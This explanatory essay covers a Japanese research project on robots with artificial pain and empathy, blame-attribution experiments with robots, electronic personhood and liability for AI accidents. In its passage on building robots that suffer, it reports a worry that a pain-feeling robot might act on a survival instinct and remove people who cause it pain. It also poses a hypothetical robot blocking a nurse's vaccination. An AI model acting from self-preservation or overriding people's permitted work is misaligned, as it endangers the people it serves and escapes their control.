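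A robot with early morality would act to relieve someone else's pain. Asada wrote in 2019 that his model of moral behaviour was still "a story of fantasy". The project's final report says that a robot would need to put its experience into words to generalise what it had learned, and that it is hard to set the threshold at which it should step in. Asada suggested that a robot that succeeded might have a right to moral treatment in return. But helpful behaviour alone doesn't establish that right, because a machine could relieve pain well without being able to suffer. The final report describes moral treatment of robots as an even harder problem than making robots moral, and one for human society to settle.

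### A robot that remembers being hit

Suppose a robot works in a carpentry workshop, and a swinging plank hits its arm. On Asada's account, the robot stores the place, strength and sharpness of the blow. Because the experience is new, it also stores the cause and what it saw just before the plank hit. The pain circuit marks all this as bad. If another plank hits the robot later, the memory becomes stronger. The robot also learns that pulling its arm back would have prevented the blow, and that rubbing the arm reduces the pain.

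Suppose a robot that has been hit on the arm sees a plank swinging towards a carpenter who is looking the other way. Asada's process starts when the robot observes someone in a painful situation, shares the emotion and recalls a similar experience. The carpenter isn't in pain yet, so the robot also has to predict that the plank will hit her. It must work out that a blow to her head would be bad for her, although it has only ever been hit on the arm and its arm isn't made of flesh. It must also keep track of whose pain this is, or it may protect itself instead.

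The robot then has to choose what to do. Pulling back its arm, its remedy for its own pain, won't help her. It could shout, catch the plank or push her out of the way, but a shout might make her turn towards the plank, catching it might break the robot's hand, and a push might send her into a saw. Asada's final instruction is to act to reduce her pain, based on the remembered experience. That gives the robot a goal but no way to compare these risks.

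A robot without a pain circuit could also save her if it could predict collisions and had instructions to prevent them. So Asada needs to show what pain adds. His best answer would be that a robot that had experienced pain could recognise dangers its programmers hadn't listed. Engineers could test that by training two robots in the same workshop, one with the circuit and one without, and comparing how they deal with unfamiliar accidents. Even if the robot with the circuit did clearly better, that would show only that the circuit was useful, not that the robot felt anything.

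### Does the robot feel anything?

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio compared a robot that detects touch and pain to one that smiles when someone talks to it. In his view, such a robot communicates something to people but doesn't compute an experience of its own. Lim and Yalçin (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but hardly anyone thinks it feels bad. They describe how a robot could send signals about its battery, temperature and movement through an artificial insula that marks them as good or bad, but they doubt that a table of bad states and programmed responses would amount to feeling.

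Asada can reply that he never proposed a fixed table. His robot would develop through its own experience and its dealings with people, and Lim and Yalçin agree that such a history could make its empathy more authentic. They compare it to a replica castle, which is more convincing if its builders used the old techniques, though even then it was never a fortress. Asada's 2019 paper lists connecting the sensory and emotional sides of pain as an unsolved problem. The closest it comes to consciousness is a model by Jihoon Park and colleagues in which a simulated body and brain switch between stable and unstable movements. Asada suggested that these might correspond to very primitive unconscious and conscious states, but this is only an analogy.

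Some philosophers doubt that people should wait for an answer before deciding how to treat robots. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) questions the practice of judging an entity's moral standing from a distance by its properties. This is a useful warning against reducing ethics to a checklist. Still, whether hitting Affetto wrongs it depends greatly on whether it feels the blow, and people's sympathy for its face can't show whether it does.

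### Empathy can choose badly

A robot could share people's pain perfectly and still act wrongly. For example, it might stop a nurse from vaccinating a frightened child because it remembers what a needle feels like.

JST's chapter discusses a related problem using the work of Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who distinguishes two modes of moral judgement. The automatic mode is fast and follows habits that work within a group. The manual mode is slow and deliberate, and people need it when groups with different values meet. Greene illustrates the difference with the trolley problem. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save the same five. According to the chapter, pushing someone is direct and intentional and triggers the automatic mode, while the death on the other track is a side effect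 that people judge in the manual mode. The chapter also notes that opposition to civil rights and to votes for women seemed natural to people who relied on automatic judgement.

The chapter acknowledges that a robot whose morality came from pain might only reproduce the automatic mode. It suggests giving the robot wide social experience and, because its body can be in only one place at a time, letting it draw on knowledge from the internet. According to the chapter, the robot's judgements would be acceptable if they matched those that people reach by deliberation, even if the robot reached them differently.

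This would help the robot with the nurse, because it could look up what vaccinations are for. But it also weakens the hypothesis, because if only the judgement counts, and the robot can reach it through general knowledge and reasoning, then a robot that can't feel pain might qualify as a moral agent too. Wide experience isn't enough in any case, since someone can know a great deal about another group and still give its interests no weight.

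Writing the right rules in advance is also hard. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* the chapter follows, discuss building artificial moral agents both from explicit principles and from learning. A robot that has only a code of principles quickly runs into the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing which of countless facts matter in a given situation. People don't fully solve this problem either, but they manage with some flexibility. The chapter concludes that a perfect artificial moral agent is as impossible as a perfect human being, but that this is no reason to give up on building a decent one.

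### Should anyone build a robot that suffers?

If the first step of the hypothesis fully succeeded, engineers would have made something that can suffer. Lim and Yalçin call this "morally fraught" and ask whether it is necessary and whether the benefits could justify it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because conscious machines might suffer.

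Asada has recognised artificial pain as an ethical issue, and he could fairly reply that giving a robot a sensor and a wince doesn't hurt anyone. But his hypothesis requires more than that. A robot that feels nothing is only skilled at responding to pain, so the steps about shared feeling fail. If the robot does feel pain, the researchers have hurt it to teach it not to hurt others, and this objection becomes stronger the better the hypothesis works.

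Lim and Yalçin point out that robots can build on one another's learning, so researchers might limit the harm by hurting only one robot and copying what it learned. That would be kinder, but the copies would remember blows they never received, which would undercut the idea that each robot understands pain because it has felt it.

A robot that wants to reduce its own pain could also endanger people. It has something like a survival instinct, and Lim and Yalçin worry that it might try to remove the sources of its pain, including people who come to it for empathy. JST's chapter connects the pain circuit with the third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which requires a robot to protect itself. But Asimov ranked that law below the ones about protecting and obeying people, so a robot must be willing to risk damage to itself for them, and feeling pain doesn't make it willing.

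The objection still allows Asada's sensors, or reflexes that protect a robot from damage. But it implies that researchers should decide where to stop before they connect those sensors to anything meant to make pain feel bad, because they would have no agreed test for whether the robot was suffering afterwards.

### What has changed since 2021

The project's final report concluded that autonomy, empathy and the learning of moral behaviour each existed in limited form, but that combining them would require further breakthroughs in the design of robots' bodies and brains. It expressed hope that researchers could combine the soft sensors with parts of the pain-processing system in a prototype. According to the report, it was more productive in the meantime to discuss the legal treatment of existing kinds of AI than that of robots with a moral sense.

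Some of the parts have improved greatly. CiNet lists a 2022 paper by M. Yunus Seker, Asada and colleagues on imitation and mirror systems in robots that use deep learning. The larger change came from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Lim and Yalçin find their conversational empathy impressive and sensitive to context, and AI agents built on them can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2019 Asada argued that deep learning was too detached from bodies and action to lead to consciousness. Language models have shown that a machine can learn to respond to people's feelings in words without a body or a pain circuit, though this doesn't refute his argument about consciousness.

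They also provide the ability to put a moral situation into words and apply the lesson elsewhere, which the final report described as necessary. A language model can explain why a swinging plank is dangerous and why a vaccination is worth the pain, though it has never been hit or pricked. This makes pain look less necessary for moral judgement than it did in 2019. Today's agents still aren't autonomous in Kawashima's sense, because they can choose their own steps but work towards a goal that someone else has set.

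The robot's body remains the harder problem. Lim and Yalçin report that processing delays, hardware limits and the difficulty of making components work together still prevent robots from responding smoothly in real time. A robot in the workshop might now predict what the plank will do to the carpenter but still reach for it too late.

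## Who is responsible when a robot causes harm

If a workshop robot reaches for a plank too late and a carpenter breaks her arm, somebody has to pay for her treatment, whether or not philosophers consider the robot autonomous. In the Legal Beings project, Kawai's group studied whom people hold responsible for such accidents, and Inatani's group studied whom the law should hold responsible.

### The nurse and the powered suit

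"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and the robot suit in JST's summary shows why the answers can differ. Suppose a nurse in a powered suit shifts her weight while lifting a patient out of bed. The suit's software treats this as the start of the lift and straightens her back too early, and the patient falls and breaks a hip.

The nurse and the suit both caused the fall, since it wouldn't have happened if she had moved later or the suit had waited. Blame also requires a mistake that someone should have avoided. The nurse may have followed her training exactly, and the engineers may have tested the software carefully. The patient needs compensation even if nobody made such a mistake. Punishment is the hardest to justify, because it condemns someone as well as putting things right.

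The suit can cause a fall, and people may get angry with it, but it owns nothing it could use to pay damages, and punishing it would be odd. In *人工知能の罪* ("The crimes of artificial intelligence"), Sato describes a dispute among lawyers about self-driving cars that kill. Some think that deleting the car's program would satisfy the public's desire for retribution. Others answer that punishment makes no sense for an AI that doesn't experience it as a burden. Destroying the program might still remove a danger, but that would be prevention rather than punishment. If Asada's pain circuit ever produced real suffering, a robot could feel a punishment, but that wouldn't be a good reason to build such a robot.

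According to JST's summary, criminal law assumes a person with free will who fully controls an object. The suit doesn't fit this assumption because it also moves its wearer.

When a hacked car injures a pedestrian, who should be punished is also a separate question from who should pay. The hacker deserves the punishment but may be impossible to find, and the pedestrian still needs money from the owner, the maker or an insurer. Asada wrote about hacked self-driving cars for the business site Toyo Keizai Online on 1 February 2019, and Inatani followed two days later with an article on the laws that self-driving cars will need.

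### A game rigged to fail

Kawai's group wanted to know how people divide blame when it is unclear who caused a failure. Tomohito Miyake, Kawai, Asada and three colleagues designed a game played for money and reported on it several times. The fullest account, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), analyses the answers of 48 Japanese adults in their twenties. Each participant played ten rounds with each of three partners: a woman, a small humanoid robot and a computer with a webcam. In every round, the two players chose separately whether to ask for more money or give way.

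| Participant | Partner | Participant's result | Partner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more | Gives way | +100 yen | +20 yen |
| Gives way | Asks for more | +20 yen | +100 yen |
| Gives way | Gives way | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for more | Asks for more | −10 yen | −10 yen |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to be selfish, and both lose if both are selfish. But they also earn nothing if both are generous, so they do well only if one is selfish and the other is generous.

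The researchers told participants, falsely, that earlier players had earned 500 yen on average. They also said that the robot and the computer could base their decisions on the participant's facial expressions. In fact, every partner asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order. A participant who always asked for more would have earned 340 yen, and only a participant who correctly guessed all ten of the partner's choices could have earned more than 500 yen.

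Afterwards, participants rated how much they and their partner had each caused the poor result, and how responsible each was for it. They also rated the partner's mind before and after the game. The researchers used these mind ratings to calculate perceived agency (how much people think a robot can plan, decide and control itself) and perceived experience (how much they think it can feel emotions or sensations).

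Participants who saw more agency in the robot after the game named it less as the cause, compared with themselves. The correlation was −0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Participants who saw more agency in the robot also held it less responsible (−0.43), while those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible (0.34). These moderate correlations each account for between 12% and 18% of the differences between participants. The amount of money either side won was not significantly related to how participants assigned cause or responsibility.

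Kawai and colleagues suggest that people who thought the robot was capable assumed the mistake was their own. People who thought it had feelings may have seen its selfish choices as deliberate.

The team concluded in its final report that people's impressions of a robot's mind influence how they blame it, but its evidence was correlational and can't show this. Participants gave the relevant ratings after the game, when they already knew that it had gone badly, and their ratings from before the game didn't predict whom they blamed. Those who blamed the robot may have rated it as less intelligent for that reason. To test whether impressions influence blame, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to a robot that seems clever and others to one that doesn't.

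The result also narrowed over time. In *Mind perception and causal attribution for failure in a game with a robot* (2019), which measured only cause, people tended to attribute failure less to partners they saw as having more agency, across the three kinds of partner. In the 2023 paper, this held only for the robot. In an earlier version, *Relationship between mind perception and responsibility in a collaborative task with an artifact* (2018), Miyake and colleagues found that people held a partner more responsible if their opinion of its mind fell during the game. In the 2023 paper, such a drop had a clear effect only on how much people saw the human partner as the cause.

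The finding about money is also limited, since nobody lost more than a few hundred yen. Kawai and colleagues accept that people might blame a robot more after a death or a large financial loss.

The final report also treats the experiment as support for the project's hypothesis that robots have degrees of autonomy and corresponding degrees of responsibility. But participants held the robot less responsible when it seemed to have more agency, which is evidence against the hypothesis if perceived agency stands for autonomy. In 2007 the psychologist Heather Gray and colleagues found that people thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death. Kawai and colleagues attribute the difference to whether people know who caused the harm. People often don't know this after an accident with a powered suit, so a maker might shift blame onto the wearer just by making the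 suit look intelligent.

### Three filmed accidents

The project also asked the public about more serious accidents, using films of three invented cases that are hard to resolve under existing law. The cases involved a conversation robot, a self-driving car and a powered suit. In 2018 the team showed films to three groups of about 50 people, beginning with high-school students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in August. A trial session at Miraikan followed that month, and the main session took place there on 14 October.

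At the main session, visitors first filled in a questionnaire alone and then discussed the difficult points with researchers from several fields. Katahira, Sakai and Ikebe (2022) wrote in the museum's report on its public research programme that many visitors were teenagers and that their comments were more useful than the researchers had expected.

According to the project's report for fiscal 2019, workshop participants who blamed the user objected to trusting AI too much, while those who blamed the maker thought it should have foreseen and prevented the danger. Some thought it wrong to put too much of the blame on either. The team then ran a large online survey, in which respondents held the robot itself less responsible than its user or maker. They were also more inclined to want an apology and an explanation from the maker than to want it punished.

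The final report gives the direction of these results but no sample size, scores or percentages, so it doesn't show whether the public almost excused the robots or blamed them only slightly less than the people involved.

*自動運転による事故と責任* ("Accidents and responsibility in automated driving") gives the finding some independent support. Tanibe and Karasawa, social psychologists at the University of Tokyo, had people read about an invented accident with a self-driving car. The respondents didn't accept that the AI was "responsible", even when it behaved as if it had a mind. Such views affect whether the public would accept a law that held robots liable, but they don't settle who ought to pay.

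People in other countries may also judge differently. Kawai and colleagues cite research showing that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, so players elsewhere might have blamed the robot more. By the end of the project, Kawai's team and Phillip Morgan's group at Cardiff University had begun comparing how far people in Japan and Britain accept the behaviour of self-driving cars.

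### Should a robot be a legal person?

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status that would let an AI system or robot hold rights or duties itself. The European Parliament raised the idea in 2017 for the most advanced robots. Its appeal is that a victim would have a party to sue even if no human had controlled what the robot did.

The law already treats some things other than people as persons. In August 2018 Konatsu Nishigai, who then led the project's work on personhood, held a seminar on the subject in Oxford. According to the project's report for fiscal 2018, speakers pointed to recent court cases about giving legal personality to nature, and to ancient Greek examples involving tools and other objects. They suggested the same reasoning might extend to robots.

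Inatani's group, which took over the question, considered the legal status of slaves in Roman law and whether Japan's emperor has constitutional rights. It decided against electronic personhood for now and gave three reasons.

- **Special criteria could exclude some people.** Human beings are legal persons simply because they were born. If a robot could qualify by being intelligent, for example, someone might ask why a newborn baby or a person with severe dementia should keep the status without passing the same test.
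- **Company law already does the work.** A company can own a robot, pay compensation and act through agents, so a new kind of person would add little.
- **People could abuse the status to escape liability.** A maker might make a dangerous robot the only party liable for its accidents and leave the victims to sue a machine with no money.

The worry about excluding people applies only if robots must qualify for personhood through mental abilities. Companies are legal persons without having minds, and no human lost rights because of it. Parliament could register robots in the same way. But a registered robot would be much like a company, so the group's point about company law counters that version of the proposal.

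The argument from abuse is weaker on its own, because owners can also avoid liability by using a company that has no money. Compulsory insurance would protect victims in both cases.

The group did not rule out a different kind of recognition for AI. Some members thought the law should treat AI as a moral or legal agent without making it a person, because they saw it as more than a tool and as an active influence on what people do. Such treatment could affect how the law judges the nurse, for example, if months of working with the suit had changed the way she lifts.

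### Accidents nobody could foresee

If the robot can't be liable, liability has to fall on the people or companies around it. Negligence usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen a danger and failed to take reasonable care to avoid it. Inatani's group argued that this test suits single dangers but not AI systems that behave statistically. The maker of such a system knows that it will sometimes fail, but not when or why. Under Japanese product liability law, victims don't have to prove negligence, but they do have to show that the product was defective. It is hard to say whether a car is defective if it makes rare mistakes but drives more safely than people do.

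An invented example shows the difficulty. Human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year. A company replaces their cars with 300,000 self-driving ones, and deaths fall to 30. One of the dead is a cyclist whom a car failed to recognise in the glare of low winter sun on a wet road. No engineer had thought of this combination, and no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed it.

A court could decide that the company wasn't negligent because it couldn't have foreseen this failure. The cyclist's family might then get nothing, and the company would have little reason to look for other rare failures. Or the court could find the company negligent because it knew its cars would kill about 30 people a year. The only sure way to avoid those deaths would have been to keep the cars off the road, and then 70 more people a year would die overall. The project described the same choice in its final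 report, between discouraging development too much and leaving it too free.

Inatani's group proposed wider use of strict liability, which is a duty to pay for harm even if no one was careless. In the example, the company would pay the family without a dispute about what it could have foreseen. If each death cost it 100 million yen, it would pay 3 billion yen a year, or 10,000 yen per car, and could include this in the price. It would also have a reason to improve the cars, because a software change that prevented ten deaths a year would save it a billion yen.

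Still, a company that only has to pay may keep the cause of an accident secret, or decide that compensation is cheaper than fixing the fault. The group therefore added deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend charges against a company that cooperates and corrects its faults. The car maker would have to hand over its records, find out why the car missed the cyclist and correct the software in all 300,000 cars. If it refused, the case would go to trial. The agreement would also suit the people in the survey who cared more about an explanation than punishment.

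If nobody could have foreseen the cyclist's death, it isn't clear what crime the company could be charged with, and prosecutors have little to bargain with unless they could win at trial. The most promising basis for a charge is the group's emphasis on a company's duty to respond after an accident. Parliament could make it a crime to conceal a known failure or leave it uncorrected, so that the company's guilt would depend on what it did after the cyclist died.

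Such agreements can fail even when the charge is clear. The US Justice Department made one with Boeing in January 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken it.

Total deaths could also fall while some road users unfairly face more risk. If human drivers had killed 10 cyclists a year and the new cars killed 15, cyclists would be in more danger even though the roads were safer overall. Compensation wouldn't justify making them bear the extra risk. Regulators would need to limit deaths in each group of road users as well as the total.

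The group based its approach on virtue ethics. In its view, theories about duties or consequences focus on single acts, while virtue ethics focuses on lasting tendencies, such as whether a company habitually investigates its near misses. The purpose of criminal punishment would then be to improve the tendencies of people and machines acting together, rather than to condemn one act. Looking at tendencies makes sense for a system that fails with some probability, but it doesn't require virtue ethics, since someone who cares only about consequences can compare how many people die each year under two laws.

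### From the project to Japanese policy

In their April 2021 report, the project's official evaluators judged that it had achieved sufficient results and praised its rethinking of criminal law as highly original. They agreed that it was too early to give AI legal personhood, but thought the question might come up again.

Their main criticism, which is fair, was that the final report didn't explain concretely what should replace personhood. The report mentions strict liability, deferred prosecution, and stopgap measures for use under existing law, but it doesn't explain how any of them would work. It describes its proposals as still abstract and far from current law.

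The evaluators also found it hard to see how the parts of the project fitted together, as their own account illustrates. They described the robot in the game as running the model of autonomy that Asada's group had developed, but in the published experiment it simply made a fixed number of selfish choices in random order.

The project had its clearest influence on policy through Inatani. He belonged to a study group on new models of governance at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and helped to draft its *Governance Innovation* report. The evaluators noted that the report's call for liability rules suited to AI reflected the project's research. The report brought the project's ideas into government, but because Inatani helped to draft it, it is weaker evidence that those ideas persuaded officials. He also presented his proposals on criminal liability to the OECD, a group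 of mostly rich democracies, in January 2020.

His successor project on the "multi-species society" ran until December 2022, according to the robotics society's committee on law and ethics. It addressed much of what the evaluators had found missing. According to its report for fiscal 2020, the project aimed to work out how to divide responsibility when people and machines act together, and to draft specific legal rules with practising lawyers and officials. It also planned an international network on law and policy, and workshops for engineers and the public.

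Since then, Japan has relied largely on guidance, contracts and a general law on AI. A METI document from April 2026 lists the ministry's guidelines on AI contracts, first published in 2018, and a contract checklist from February 2025. The document also describes the AI law of May 2025, which puts the national government in charge of coordinating AI policy and sets out the responsibilities of others involved. The law did not introduce strict liability for AI accidents or deferred prosecution agreements.

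A hospital and a manufacturer can agree in advance, by contract, which of them pays if a powered suit drops a patient. Contracts do less for outsiders such as the cyclist in the example, who had no contract with the car company. Her family would still depend on the general law of negligence, product liability and road accidents.
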